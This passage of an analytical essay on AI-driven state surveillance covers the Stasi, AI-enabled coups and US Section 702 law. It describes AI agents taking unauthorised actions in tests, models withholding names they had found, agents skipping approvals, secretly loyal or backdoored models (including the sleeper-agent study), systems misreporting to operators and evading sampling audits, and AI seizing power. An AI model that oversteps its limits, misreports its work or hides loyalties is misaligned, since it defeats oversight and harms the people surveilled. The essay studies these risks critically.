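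It is less clear that an agent could do all of this reliably without help. Suppose an investigation takes 20 steps and the agent gets each one right 98 percent of the time. If its errors are independent, it completes the investigation without a mistake only 67 percent of the time (0.98^20), so about 3,300 of every 10,000 investigations would contain at least one error. If it got each step right 99.9 percent of the time, about 200 would. Better models could therefore greatly reduce the number of investigations with errors, but an agent that linked the wrong phone to Anna at the start might do everything else correctly and still accuse the wrong woman.

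An agency might put up with those errors. Officials in Xinjiang carried on despite finding dead people's documents among their leads, and the Israeli army, according to the officers, accepted that one target in ten was wrong. A government willing to take such risks could use an agent even if it was not very accurate.

The agency would also have to trust the agent to stay within its instructions, and recent tests give good reason not to. In 2026, AI agents under test took unauthorised actions on real computer systems, some belonging to outside organisations. OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed such cases. Some occurred in tests of hacking ability, where finding a way into computers is part of the task, so the cases don't show how often an agent that sorts mail would overstep. But they show that an instruction or a test boundary may not be enough to keep a capable agent within its limits.

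An agent with access to surveillance data could do harm without breaking into anything. If its task were to find out who was helping Rui, it might read Anna's letters to her lawyer or search her neighbours' messages because they seemed useful. It might also skip a required approval that was slowing it down. It could do all this with no aim beyond finishing the task. These searches would come from an authorised account and could look much like an analyst's normal work.

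This is also a problem for the scale of autonomy, which assumes that a system stays at the level its operators chose. An agent that an agency allowed only to answer questions might in fact be deciding what to collect. An officer who read only its final answer could miss this, as with the models that found names and then withheld them. To catch this, the officer would need a complete record of what the agent did, kept where the agent could not alter it. Even then, switching the agent off would not recover any data it had already sent elsewhere.

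## How a small group could direct the whole system

Police in Xinjiang and intelligence officers in Israel mostly went along with their systems. Any of them could still have refused or talked to outsiders, though, and six of the Israelis did talk. A government that used software in their place would have fewer employees who could get in its way, so a small group might be able to run the whole system. The argument has four steps:

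1. Until now, a state that wanted to watch and control a large population has needed many people to cooperate.
2. Some of those people refused orders, dragged their feet or told outsiders, and this limited what rulers could do.
3. AI can do much of their work.
4. A group that controls the models and the data therefore needs fewer people's consent.

The conclusion follows only if the software replaces the people who would have refused and does not itself refuse.

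### The people the Stasi needed

The East German secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time staff in 1989 and at least 170,000 informants, who reported on colleagues, neighbours and sometimes relatives. The country had about 16 million people, so roughly one in 61 worked or informed for the Stasi. The same share of the United States population would be about 5.4 million people.

AI could take over some of the Stasi's work much more easily than the rest:

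| Stasi work | What could replace it | Who would still have to help |
|---|---|---|
| Opening letters and listening to calls | Language models that transcribe and read | Technicians, and someone to check samples |
| Reporting private conversations | Intercepted messages, phone locations and purchased data | Informants, wherever people talk without a phone nearby |
| Keeping a file on each person | Record linkage | Clerks who correct wrong merges |
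| Deciding who was an enemy | A model that ranks people | Someone who chooses what counts as hostile |
| Arresting, questioning and guarding people | Automatic penalties, such as a cancelled passport, in some cases | Police and jailers |

Reading is the easiest job to hand over to models, because they do it so cheaply. Informants are harder to replace. Phones now supply much of what informants used to, but a group that meets in a kitchen and leaves its phones at home would still have to worry mainly about someone in the room informing on them.

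It is less clear how much these helpers restrained their rulers, since most people who work in such systems do what their superiors ask. The Stasi's staff and informants kept it running for almost forty years. The leaked Xinjiang figures suggest that officers there cleared very few of the people their platform flagged. The NSA collected Americans' telephone records under court orders for seven years before Snowden's documents exposed the programme.

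Refusals matter more when a ruler asks for something extreme. On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, and the security forces waiting for them did not shoot. The Berlin Wall opened a month later. The Stasi knew a great deal about the opposition, but its files were of little use to the government once the security forces would not act on them. A few people in the right posts can also refuse, as senior Justice Department officials did in 2004 when they would not approve part of a secret NSA programme. A ruler who used AI to replace only the obedient majority would gain little, because the few who refuse are the ones who have blocked orders in the past.

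### Three routes to a coup

The most detailed analysis of how AI could remove this restraint is *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), published by the research institute Forethought. Davidson studies how fast AI might advance and how people might use it to seize power, and he discusses both subjects in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (Filan, 2025). *AI-Enabled Coups* focuses on future systems that outperform the best human experts at skills such as planning, hacking and weapons design. It argues that such systems could let one person or a very small group take over even an established democracy, and describes three things that would make this easier.

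*Singular loyalty* means that AI systems obey one leader personally, instead of the law or the office he holds. Today, a head of government who wants to stay in power illegally needs soldiers, police and officials to cooperate. If he could replace enough of them with AI systems that follow only his orders, he would not have to persuade anyone.

The leader is most exposed while he is still making the change, because the remaining staff can see where it is going. Surveillance could help him remove those who might resist early on. Suppose that 100 of an agency's 10,000 employees would resist or leak, and that software reading their messages detects 90 of them but also wrongly flags 5 percent of everyone else. It would flag 585 people, about 85 percent of whom would have done nothing. The list would be useless as evidence in court, but the leader could quietly move all 585 to unimportant jobs,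 and he would miss only ten potential resisters. False positives are much less of an obstacle to a purge than to a search for terrorists, because the leader cares little about the people he wrongly moves.

*Secret loyalty* is harder to detect. Someone inside an AI company builds a system that appears to serve the government but actually serves the builder. The system passes the government's tests and is installed, then acts on its hidden loyalty later, perhaps when it receives a signal. If the company uses its models to build their successors, a disloyal model might pass the loyalty on without further human help.

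Such a model would be especially useful to a plotter if an intelligence agency used it. The agency would supply the data, so he would not need to bribe a congressman or frighten a senator as Greer does. If the agency began to investigate him, the model could leave his name out of its reports and warn him.

The possibility of hidden loyalties has some experimental support. In 2024 researchers led by Evan Hubinger at Anthropic trained a model to write safe code when its prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert weaknesses when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. However, the researchers had planted only one simple trigger. A model that could carry out a plot would be much harder to build, because it would have to recognise the right moment, act sensibly in situations nobody had planned for and keep the secret from people who were looking for it.

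*Exclusive access* means that a few people can use capabilities that nobody else has. This could happen if one company pulled far ahead, particularly if its AI were speeding up its research. Its leaders, or officials working with them, could use thousands of copies of the best model for planning, persuasion and hacking while their opponents had only weaker models. The group would learn through surveillance which legislators were in debt, which generals were unhappy and what its rivals intended to do next. It could even hack systems to get data that no agency had agreed to share. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview to prevent misuse, but this left the NSA with a hacking tool that most institutions that might check the agency did not have.

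The researchers recommend that AI companies forbid such uses, audit their models for secret loyalties and share their strongest systems with several parties. They want governments to set rules for their own use of AI, supervise the leading companies more closely and buy from several independent suppliers for critical work. Using several suppliers would help most against secret loyalties, because a plotter would have to corrupt models at more than one company, but it would help less against a president who wanted obedient systems from every supplier.

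### Amodei's warning and his critics

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, makes a similar argument in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He writes that autocracies have been constrained by their need for people to carry out orders, since people often have limits to how inhumane they will be. He expects powerful AI to remove that constraint. It could break into computers anywhere, read everyone's communications and list the government's critics, including people who never voiced their criticism openly.

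Current models could produce such a list, though the experiment on Republicans and Democrats suggests it would contain many errors. Amodei is writing about much stronger systems.

Amodei worries most about the Chinese Communist Party, but he ranks democracies with advanced AI second and includes AI companies further down. He argues that laws and norms normally stop a democracy's army and intelligence services from turning against the public, but that a tool that needs very few operators could get around them. He most fears that a handful of people could run an army of autonomous drones without anyone else's cooperation. He accepts that such weapons do not exist yet, and suggests that branches of government other than the executive may need to oversee them directly.

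He also answers the objection that competing powers would keep one another in check. Two countries with equally good AI might be unable to conquer each other, but each could still repress its own citizens, who would have no comparable AI to defend themselves. This seems right, since a balance of power between the US and China would not by itself protect Anna from the US government.

The Decoder argues that Anthropic's products could strengthen autocracy at home even if they respect the limits its CEO has stated, because its models run on classified networks through partners such as Palantir, whose software ICE uses to track migrants. UIC Law Library's *Navigating the Anthropic CEO's Technological Adolescence* objects that he treats the commercial race as a force of nature, when company leaders like him choose to take part in it.

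Amodei admits that tools built to resist autocracies could produce tyranny in the countries that build them, and he says the governance of AI companies deserves a lot of scrutiny. He still wants to supply democracies with powerful AI, within limits. Someone has to enforce those limits, and he argues that AI makes enforcement harder by reducing the number of people whose cooperation a government needs. On this point his warning is stronger than his remedy, although Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, thought his remedies more worth reading than his warnings.

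### Who could still get in the way

Police are the most obvious remaining obstacle. Suppose an arrest takes four officers half a day. Arresting 10,000 protesters would take 20,000 officer-days, and guards would then have to hold them somewhere. This would be hard without many willing officers. But if surveillance identified the protests' 200 organisers, arresting them would take only 400 officer-days, which 200 loyal officers could manage in two days. Good information therefore reduces the need for force without removing it. Penalties that a computer can carry out, such as freezing a bank account, reduce it further.

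Using surveillance to find and arrest organisers works best against a movement that depends on a few of them. If people keep protesting after the arrests, as they did in East Germany, the government again needs large numbers of police. Autonomous weapons could reduce that need, which is why the argument about AI coups depends more on robots and drones than on surveillance.

Agencies are another obstacle because they guard their records and budgets and sometimes compete, as the NSA did with Poindexter. A small group would have to overcome this resistance at many agencies, and more officials would learn what it was doing with each attempt. But a president can order agencies to share their records, and an AI agent could combine them without a merger that everyone would notice.

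If one AI company refuses to let its model search Americans' messages, a competitor may accept the contract. The Pentagon already has several suppliers, and an agency could also use a downloadable model, so no single company can prevent these searches by refusing.

The model itself might refuse, since companies train their models to turn down some harmful requests. This could stop an official acting alone who tried to misuse a commercial model. Refusals would be less effective against people who control the model, because they could retrain it or ask for a version with fewer restrictions. Users without that control can also sometimes get around the safeguards, as Li did.

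A smaller staff also contains fewer potential leakers. Suppose each insider has a one-in-1,000 chance of exposing the system in any year, independently of the others. With *n* insiders over *t* years, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.999^(*n* × *t*):

| Insiders | Chance of exposure in one year | Chance of exposure in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 10% |
| 100 | 10% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 63% | Nearly 100% |

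Cutting the staff from 1,000 to 10 makes exposure much less likely. A ruler would also choose the ten for their loyalty, which might reduce the risk further. But each of the ten would know most of the plan, while an analyst among 1,000 might see only a list of translated emails and have nothing important to reveal. An illegal plan might also trouble people who would never have leaked an ordinary intelligence programme.

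AI probably weakens refusal more than it weakens leaking. One leaker can expose a programme of any size, as Snowden did, but one person's refusal usually achieves little because a manager can give the work to someone else. Refusal is more effective when the law requires that person's approval or when many colleagues refuse too. A ruler who needs only ten people can fairly easily replace one who objects, but she could still leak what she has seen.

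The argument is therefore strongest for reading, sorting and choosing targets, where AI can already replace a great deal of labour. It is much weaker for the use of force, at least until machines can do the work of soldiers and police. A small group could use today's AI to find and harass its opponents with fewer helpers than the Stasi needed, but it would still need soldiers and police if large numbers of citizens resisted.

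### When the operators depend on the system

All of this assumes the small group really directs its system. In *Person of Interest*, Control can keep believing that she runs the programme because nearly everything she knows about it comes from Samaritan.

The same thing could happen to the head of a real agency. Suppose she orders the system to stop monitoring journalists, and it reports that it has stopped. If she has no independent record of its searches, that report is her only evidence. The system also decides which of the day's billion messages she hears about and which responses it offers her, so it could withhold an option without her knowing.

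The system could do this without having aims of its own. It might be secretly loyal to someone else, or it might leave out bad news because its training rewarded answers that people liked. The reports would be equally reassuring in each case, so she could not tell from them whether she had a disobedient system, a traitor at the supplier or a software fault.

Leaders have always depended on summaries, and human subordinates also mislead them. But human staff compete and gossip, so a leader may still find out. A deputy who wants his boss's job may tell the minister that the boss's figures are wrong, and a field officer may complain that a report left out what he saw. A leader who replaces his staff with AI loses people who could warn him or refuse his orders.

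A commenter on LessWrong's page for *AI-Enabled Coups* argues that people who use AI to seize power have to trust it, because they cannot easily use other people to control it at the same time. An attempted coup would therefore make it much easier for an AI with its own aims to take power. This gives an ambitious leader a selfish reason to keep human checks, though he may not notice the danger or may think his own staff are more dangerous.

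The leader could also have someone read a random sample of the original messages and compare it with the reports. If the system hid one important message in every 10,000, a small team reading 1,000 messages a day would have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one within a month. If it hid only 100 well-chosen messages out of a billion, the same team would have less than a 4 percent chance in a year. Sampling would catch a broad distortion but would probably miss a careful one. It would also fail if the system chose the sample or if the readers did not recognise what mattered.

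No public evidence shows that an intelligence agency has lost control of a system in this way. The nearest evidence comes from tests in which AI agents exceeded their instructions and models withheld names they had already found. People at the agencies still read original material and receive reports from human sources, which gives them ways to notice a loss of control. The agencies would depend more on the software if they cut these staff, even if the software did not change.

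### Who has authority in Washington

The president directs the US executive branch, which includes the intelligence agencies, the armed forces and the FBI. Below him, the Director of National Intelligence heads the intelligence community, oversees its main budget and advises the president. Jay Clayton, a former corporate lawyer, financial regulator and federal prosecutor, has been director since 3 August 2026. The director does not run most of the agencies from day to day. The NSA, for example, is part of the Pentagon, and the FBI is part of the Justice Department.

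On 4 October President Trump put Clayton in charge of a new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. Five days earlier, Trump had ordered agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" wherever the law permits, so the name does not mean that the government has a new kind of system. According to his announcement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026), the force is to coordinate federal efforts "to ensure that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence" and to protect Americans' interests and improve their lives. It will also handle the government's contacts with AI companies, consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure.

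Clayton shares the leadership with three officials. Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, Emil Michael is the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Scott Kupor runs the office that manages the federal workforce. In this role they report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

According to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*, the force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the government should do about them. If that period began with the announcement, the report is due around 1 February 2027. STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026) says the force will also examine how organisations report hacks and other incidents involving AI, and how the government could use its existing powers to respond better. Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move* describes the force's job as coordination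 rather than conventional regulation.

Clayton's appointment gives one person responsibilities that different people could have held. He helps to authorise Section 702 collection, and his office publishes the yearly counts that outsiders use to follow it. He now also leads policy on the technology that could analyse the collected data. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* that his new role covers broad discussions of domestic technology and economic policy. The force's stated purposes do not include surveillance, though, and the announcement gives it no power to search intelligence data or order an agency to do so.

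There is a reasonable case for choosing him, because AI systems can break into computers and help foreign spies, and an intelligence chief can see secret information about both. He told The Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", which explains why the administration wants someone concerned with foreign competition. But the same concern could make him slower to support limits on how his own agencies use AI. None of the four leaders comes from a court, Congress or a body that oversees surveillance, so someone outside the force would have to raise that objection.

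Clayton has much less control than one senator's approval gives Greer. He cannot authorise Section 702 collection without the Attorney General and the FISA Court, and he does not command the NSA. But the president chooses the Attorney General, the intelligence director and the defence secretary. A president who wanted to misuse the system could bring those officials together without the task force and dismiss any who refused, but could not dismiss the judges or members of Congress.

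## What US law counts as a search when a machine does the reading

Judges can block misuse of a surveillance system only where the law gives them something to rule on, and in US surveillance law that is often a *search* or a *query*. Congress and the courts developed the rules for both with people in mind, such as an analyst who types Anna's address into a database and reads the results. They have not settled whether the same rules cover software that reads everyone's mail before anyone asks about Anna.

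### Four points where the rules apply

The rules on Section 702 messages apply when an agency acquires a message, searches for it, decides how long to keep it and shares what it learns, and they all work partly because people are slow.

| Point | Main rule | What the rule assumes | What a language model could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquisition | An analyst writes down why each selector should yield intelligence from a foreigner abroad | Analysts can justify only so many targets | Software could propose and document targets by the thousand |
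| Query | The analyst needs a foreign intelligence purpose, reasonably narrow terms and a factual reason, with extra rules for US persons | Someone finds Anna by typing her name, number or address | The model could find her by the meaning of what she wrote |
| Retention | Most information about Americans has to go after five years, unless a senior official finds in writing that intelligence work needs it | Staff can review only a small part before the deadline | The model could write a reason for keeping nearly everything |
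| Dissemination | Reports hide Anna's name, and officials who want it must ask | Readers cannot work out the name themselves | The model could identify her from the other details, with no request on record |

Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* raises most of these concerns. It is as critical of the agencies as its companion piece on purchased data. A model could write so many justifications for keeping messages that the official's signature became a formality. Analysts might also mark more messages as worth keeping, hoping a model would find something a person had missed.

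If acquisition grew, outsiders might find it hard to tell, because the yearly report counts only foreign targets and the NSA has refused to estimate how many Americans' messages it collects along with the targets'.

### Whether software can invade privacy

Richard Posner, then a federal appeals judge, defended machine reading in the Washington Post in December 2005, days after the press revealed that the NSA had been intercepting some Americans' international communications without warrants. He argued that a computer is not sentient, so it cannot invade anyone's privacy by sorting their messages. He thought the sorting even protected privacy by keeping most messages from reaching an intelligence officer. Google's promise about Gmail, which Nolan used to explain the Machine, relied on much the same idea.

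According to *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries*, a 2026 article in the Texas Law Review, most legal scholars still think a computer cannot intrude on anyone by itself. The law professor Orin Kerr argues that a digital search invades privacy when it exposes information to a human observer. He leaves AI searches out of his argument because nobody can see exactly how the software reaches its results. The article applies his test to them anyway. It treats information inside an automated system as inert until the system produces something people can observe, such as a page of text or an action.

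Restore the Fourth's *Why Bother “Querying” FISA Databases When You Can “Prompt” Instead?* (2026) takes the opposite position. The civil liberties group wants the law to count a query each time a government language model takes in an American's communications, and to treat each one as a separate event under the Fourth Amendment, which bans unreasonable searches and usually requires a warrant based on probable cause.

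There are good reasons to worry about the reading itself. Once a model has inferred from Anna's letters that she is ill, her illness stays secret only as long as nobody asks the model about it. And if she knows that software evaluates every letter, she may write less freely to Rui, whether or not an officer ever sees the result.

But a rule that covered all machine reading would be very hard to apply. An agency often cannot tell which messages involve Americans until software has examined them, so it would need the results of the examination to know whether the examination was allowed. The rule would also cover a model that read Anna's mail only to delete it or hide her name.

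### What the FISA Court has approved

The FISA Court's position lies between these two. In 2023 it approved NSA rules that separate *processing* from querying. An NSA computer is processing when it makes raw data readable or acts to "identify, curate, label, or organize" the data. Analysts must write a justification for a query, but processing doesn't need one. An action stops counting as processing if it shows the information to a person, or if software uses the information for investigation, analysis or prevention, even if no person looks at it.

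The judges' example of an algorithm that puts an American on a no-fly list by itself is a serious problem for Posner's argument, because Anna would miss her flight even though no officer had read any of her mail. The Texas Law Review article deals with this problem by counting the listing as something people can observe.

The court recognized an exception for processing that Section 702 itself does not contain. It reasoned that a query means retrieving something, and that privacy is at risk only when someone or something inspects or uses what is retrieved. It applied the exception to a secret NSA system that automatically sorts messages into smaller datasets. Analysts still had to write a proper query to see anything in those datasets, which were less likely to contain Americans' information.

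In 2024 the court approved a CIA system that mines Section 702 data as soon as it arrives. An analyst must choose to use it when making a query, and it returns only material related to the search terms. The government has blacked out the technical details of both systems. *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* infers that they probably resemble a search engine built on a language model, which finds messages by meaning rather than exact words. The guess is reasonable, but the public parts of the rulings do not confirm it.

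If the guess is right, the definition of processing would apparently allow a model to read all of Anna's letters, label her a likely protester and store the label, as long as nobody looked at the label and no other program acted on it.

The article argues, more optimistically, that the rulings effectively keep a person in charge of every query, because the law requires a factual reason before the search and current AI could not give one without first looking at the protected data. That seems too confident, since a language model could write a plausible reason from news reports or an earlier intelligence report on Rui. Whether the requirement keeps a person in charge then depends on whether someone checks the reason.

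### One prompt under both views

Suppose an analyst gives an AI model emails collected under Section 702 and types "list everyone in this dataset likely to attend a protest". The model goes through the messages of a million people and returns 4,000 names, including Anna's.

In Posner's view, the 996,000 people not on the list have lost no privacy, and the other 4,000 lose some when the analyst opens the list. In Restore the Fourth's view, the agency has searched every American among the million, and the analyst needed permission before pressing the key.

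Under the FISA Court's definition, the prompt is almost certainly a query, because the analyst is using words to retrieve the contents of messages. A reviewer who applied the existing rules honestly would reject it, because going to a protest is not foreign intelligence and "everyone" is not a narrow term. The reviewer would not have to decide whether computers can invade privacy.

A more careful analyst could ask for everyone likely to attend protests linked to a foreign terrorist group. The Trump administration has given terrorism designations to alleged antifa affiliates in Europe and to Palestinian non-profits. According to Just Security, these designations could let the government use foreign intelligence powers on Americans with only a distant connection to those groups. The new prompt has a foreign purpose, and the analyst can justify it with facts about the group, without anyone having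 to write down a reason for looking at Anna.

Analysts would need at least 4,000 search terms, each with its own justification, to reach 4,000 Americans by typing their identifiers. The prompt reaches the same people in one search. It might not appear in the yearly count of US-person terms, since nobody entered an American's name or address. A court could interpret the law to cover a prompt that predictably retrieves Americans' messages. If the FISA Court has ruled on language models, the ruling is secret.

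Posner's supporters are probably right that software does little harm to someone whose mail it reads and passes over, but their argument is weaker for the people on the list. By the time an officer sees Anna's name, whoever wrote the prompt has already made the important choice, to look for protesters. A rule that protects her only when somebody types her name applies too late or not at all.

### The filter tools

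The agencies have already disputed this question before the FISA Court over much simpler software. In October 2018 the court ruled that the FBI's search rules broke the law because they did not keep a record of each US-person term, according to Lawfare's summary of the decisions. The court also objected that the rules did not make agents justify those searches properly. Under stricter rules that Congress passed in 2024, an FBI agent must record a reason and get approval from a supervisor or a lawyer before searching with a US-person term, and the Justice Department audits the searches.

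A filter tool can get around these steps. Public descriptions leave gaps, but one appears to work roughly like this:

1. An FBI agent searches for Rui's address, which is allowed because he is a foreign target.
2. The computer retrieves his messages, and the filter lists the people who took part in them.
3. The agent picks Anna from the list, and the screen shows only the messages that involve her.

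The agent is now reading Anna's letters, though it never entered her name as a search term. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center, a legal institute that campaigns for a warrant requirement, told The American Prospect (2026) that the information on such lists "had already been pulled from the bigger pile". She said it was still unclear how analysts pick out particular Americans.

Justice Department officials discovered one such tool at the FBI in August 2024, four months after Congress passed the stricter rules. According to the Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026), the FBI did not count or audit the searches made with it, record the reasons for them, or get the required approvals. The FISA Court described the problem in a March 2025 opinion, which the government has released in redacted form.

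Accounts differ on what happened next. Mediafax's *Guvernul SUA ține secretă o hotărâre*, a Romanian report based on WIRED's, says the FBI switched off its "participants filter" in March 2025 and restarted it after the Justice Department approved changes. The Brennan Center describes the FBI using a second, similar tool with the department's apparent approval. By either account, FBI agents had such a filter again within about a year.

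On 17 March 2026 the FISA Court approved another year of collection but objected to the filters. The New York Times revealed the objection on 9 April, and no outsider has been able to check the coverage against the opinion. The evidence for the main claims varies:

| Claim | Public basis |
|---|---|
| The FBI used a filter in 2024 without the required records and approvals | The FISA Court's redacted opinion of March 2025 |
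| In March 2026 the court ordered agencies to rebuild their filters | The New York Times, citing talking points that the administration sent to Congress |
| Narrowing results to one American's messages is a search for that person | The New York Times, describing the court's reasoning |
| The NSA and the CIA have similar tools | Press reports |
| The court found "major compliance problems" | Senator Ron Wyden, a member of the Senate Intelligence Committee |
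| The Justice Department was appealing | The New York Times, with no known outcome |

The talking points are fairly strong evidence that the court ordered changes, because the administration had no reason to invent an embarrassing ruling. No public information shows how many Americans the filters singled out or whether any agent used them for an improper purpose. Wyden has read the opinion, but he is a leading critic of the programme and cannot publish its contents.

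The government has not publicly explained its legal argument. It could point out that filtering messages already on the agent's screen collects and retrieves nothing new. It could also cite the court's 2023 reasoning, which treated everything from typing the terms to retrieving the messages as one action. On that reading, choosing Anna is just the last step in the search for Rui. But the agent chooses her to read her letters, and the processing rules never allowed software to show people's messages to an officer without a query.

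Officials have defended the FBI's record in general terms. International Business Times UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance* reports that a government fact sheet dated eight days after the ruling put the FBI's compliance on searches for Americans at 98.9 percent and said two offices had reviewed all of those searches. Homeland Security Newswire reports that the FBI's director, Kash Patel, later told Congress the rate was over 99 percent "per the FISA Court itself". The Justice Department's inspector general found a similar rate, 98.6 percent for the year to April 2025, but found the FBI's auditing office understaffed. He would not conclude that the FBI's problems were "entirely in the past".

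These percentages could be accurate for logged searches and still overstate compliance, because auditors can check only the searches in the log. Suppose the FBI logs 1,000 searches, 989 of which follow the rules, and its agents use a filter to make another 1,000 unlogged selections without approval. The published compliance rate would be 98.9 percent, but the true rate would be 49.5 percent. The real number of filter selections is unknown, so the true rate could be close to the published one or far below it.

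The government has missed two dates for releasing the opinion. On 30 April the leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee, Tom Cotton (Republican) and Mark Warner (Democrat), wrote that they expected its release within 15 days to inform the debate on renewing Section 702. *Wyden Secures Commitment to Release Classified Surveillance Opinion Before FISA 702 Debate*, from Senator Ron Wyden's office, reproduces their letter. Officials were free to ignore it, and the opinion was still secret when Section 702 lapsed in June.

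The second date was a legal deadline. Officials had 180 days, until 13 September, to declassify the opinion or publish a summary of its legal conclusions. Todd Blanche, now the Attorney General, had told senators in July that he expected to release it before then. On 26 October Wyden and Senator Adam Schiff demanded, by 6 November, the opinion and the names of those responsible for the delay. The privacy group EPIC, which had also asked ODNI for the opinion in October, sued on 24 November because ODNI had not responded.

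### Prompts as filters

A language model can do what the filters did without offering a list of names. Suppose the agent who has pulled up Rui's mail asks a model which of his correspondents seems most sympathetic to him. The model returns Anna's name and her five most revealing letters. The agent has again reached one American's messages through a search for a foreigner.

If the New York Times described the court's reasoning correctly, asking the model about Rui's friends should require the same approvals as clicking Anna's name in a menu. Those approvals are harder to apply to the question, because the agent learns Anna's name only from the answer. An agent who picks her from the menu knows whose data he is about to read and could write a justification first.

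Restore the Fourth imagines a broader prompt that asks for every message with more than a 50 percent chance of containing evidence of terrorism, under any definition in US law. The group expects that agents would not have to log such prompts. No public document shows an agency taking that view, and a computer can record a prompt as easily as a search term. But even a perfect log would contain only the question about terrorism and the answer identifying Anna, with no reason for suspecting her.

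Goitein wants Congress to define a query as any search made to find or reach an American's information, however the system retrieves it. Her definition would clearly cover the filters but might not cover the protest prompt, because the analyst could claim to have been looking for a foreign group's supporters and to have found Americans by chance. Restore the Fourth's definition would cover the prompt, but it would also count much harmless indexing as queries.

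### Whether a query needs a warrant

Four appeals courts have accepted that the government may collect Americans' messages incidentally while it targets foreigners abroad. The courts disagree about what officials may do with the messages afterwards. Administrations of both parties have maintained that the government needs no warrant to search what it has collected lawfully.

The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, rejected this in 2019 in the case of Agron Hasbajrami, a Brooklyn resident charged with supporting terrorism. The judges held that searching stored messages for information about an American is a separate event under the Fourth Amendment and must be reasonable in its own right, and suggested that it might require a warrant. They compared the messages to a phone, which police usually need a warrant to search even after seizing it lawfully. They were also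 concerned about the size of the collection and how long after the interception an official might search it.

They sent the case back to Brooklyn. In a ruling made public in January 2025, the district judge held that the FBI's warrantless searches for Hasbajrami's messages had violated the Fourth Amendment. But Locke Step points out in *The Writ Rides the Defense Bill* that she let the government keep the evidence.

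The FISA Court disagrees with the Second Circuit. In April 2024 it held that searches for Americans are not separate Fourth Amendment events. It weighed the government's interest in national security against the effect on privacy and found that the rules for targeting, minimisation and querying protected Americans well enough. The special appeals court above it has not decided the question. For now the FISA Court's view has far more effect, because that court approves the rules analysts follow. The Brooklyn ruling did not change the evidence in its own case.

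*Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* sides with the FISA Court, arguing that the comparison with a phone fails because a phone may contain a person's whole life, while the agencies hold only messages connected with foreign targets. This is true of most Americans in the data, but Anna has written to her cousin for ten years. A language model can also learn much more from a narrow set of messages than an ordinary search can, as one did when it guessed people's politics from comments about music and religion. As models get better at this, Anna is less protected by the fact that the agency has only part of her mail.

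A warrant would suit a search for Anna by name, since an agent could identify her to a judge and present the evidence against her. It would not suit the protest prompt, because the agent could not show probable cause against 4,000 people the model had not yet picked. A court could forbid such prompts, or it could let the model run and require a warrant before anyone opened an American's messages. The second option would still leave the agency with a machine-made list of probable protesters.

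### Data the government buys

The rules for Section 702 queries don't apply to location data that an agency buys from a broker. The Supreme Court held in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) that police need a warrant to force a phone company to hand over seven days of a person's past locations. Before that, courts had generally treated information people gave to a bank or a phone company as outside the Fourth Amendment.

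In June 2026, in *Chatrie v. United States*, the court extended this protection to shorter periods. Police investigating a robbery in Virginia had asked Google which phones were near the scene, without naming a suspect. According to Just Security, the court reasoned that even a brief location history could reveal a visit to a psychiatrist, an abortion clinic or a political rally.

The agencies argue that these cases apply only when the government forces a company to hand over records. A broker sells Anna's movements willingly, and an advertiser could buy the same file. Neither case involved a purchase, so the question remains open. The argument's weakness is that the Supreme Court based the protection largely on what the records reveal about a person. A record of Anna's visit to a clinic reveals the same thing whether the phone company was forced to hand it over or a weather app sold it.

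In the protest prompt, an agency would now generally need a warrant to force a company to reveal who had been at a rally. But if the agency already owned a broker's file, it could use a model to find which phones had been at the last three rallies and where their owners slept.

The agencies' 2024 framework for bought data promises extra care with "sensitive" information but does not name location data as an example. Each agency decides for itself whether a dataset contains a "substantial" volume of Americans' personal details, or more than a trivial amount of information about their activities that reveals a "pattern of life". An agency that finds a dataset sensitive can restrict access, require written reasons or delete Americans' details, and it chooses which of these steps to take. The framework does not address what a language model might infer from data that looked harmless when the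 agency bought it.

Rules on AI might have filled this gap. In 2024, President Biden issued a memorandum and a framework for national security uses of AI, which Just Security considered a step forward but too dependent on agencies supervising themselves. President Trump cancelled both in June 2026. The policy he replaced them with requires national security AI to comply with privacy law but doesn't explain how. A more detailed policy was due in September.

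### Collection that no court approves

Executive Order 12333 leaves outsiders even less to enforce. The Attorney General must approve the rules for handling Americans' information and find probable cause before an agency uses the most intrusive methods on a particular American. But an agency can collect in bulk abroad without targeting anyone in particular. CIA bulk programmes have swept up Americans' financial records, and SOMALGET reportedly recorded nearly all of one country's mobile calls.

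The executive branch writes the rules for searching these collections and supervises its own compliance. Like the Section 702 rules, they limit how long data can be kept and provide for hiding names, but they are generally weaker and vary between agencies. Just Security notes that the FBI has no specific rules for searching this data for Americans. Its agents need only have a "valid purpose" and obey the law and the Constitution. No yearly report gives the number of searches.

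The FISA Court found out about the filter tools because it must approve the search rules for Section 702 every year, and the Justice Department reported the FBI's violations to it. No judge has a similar role under the executive order. An agency's own lawyers could make the final decision that a model reading a country's phone calls was only processing them, and Americans whose calls were included would probably never find out.

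An agency could also use weakly protected data to gain access to data with stricter rules. A model might find from a broker's file that Anna's phone was at a meeting of a group with foreign ties. An analyst could then cite the meeting as the factual reason for searching her Section 702 messages by name. The log would show the search with a justification and a lawyer's approval, so an auditor who checked only the log would have no reason to ask how the agency became interested in her.

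## What courts, Congress, watchdogs and whistleblowers have caught

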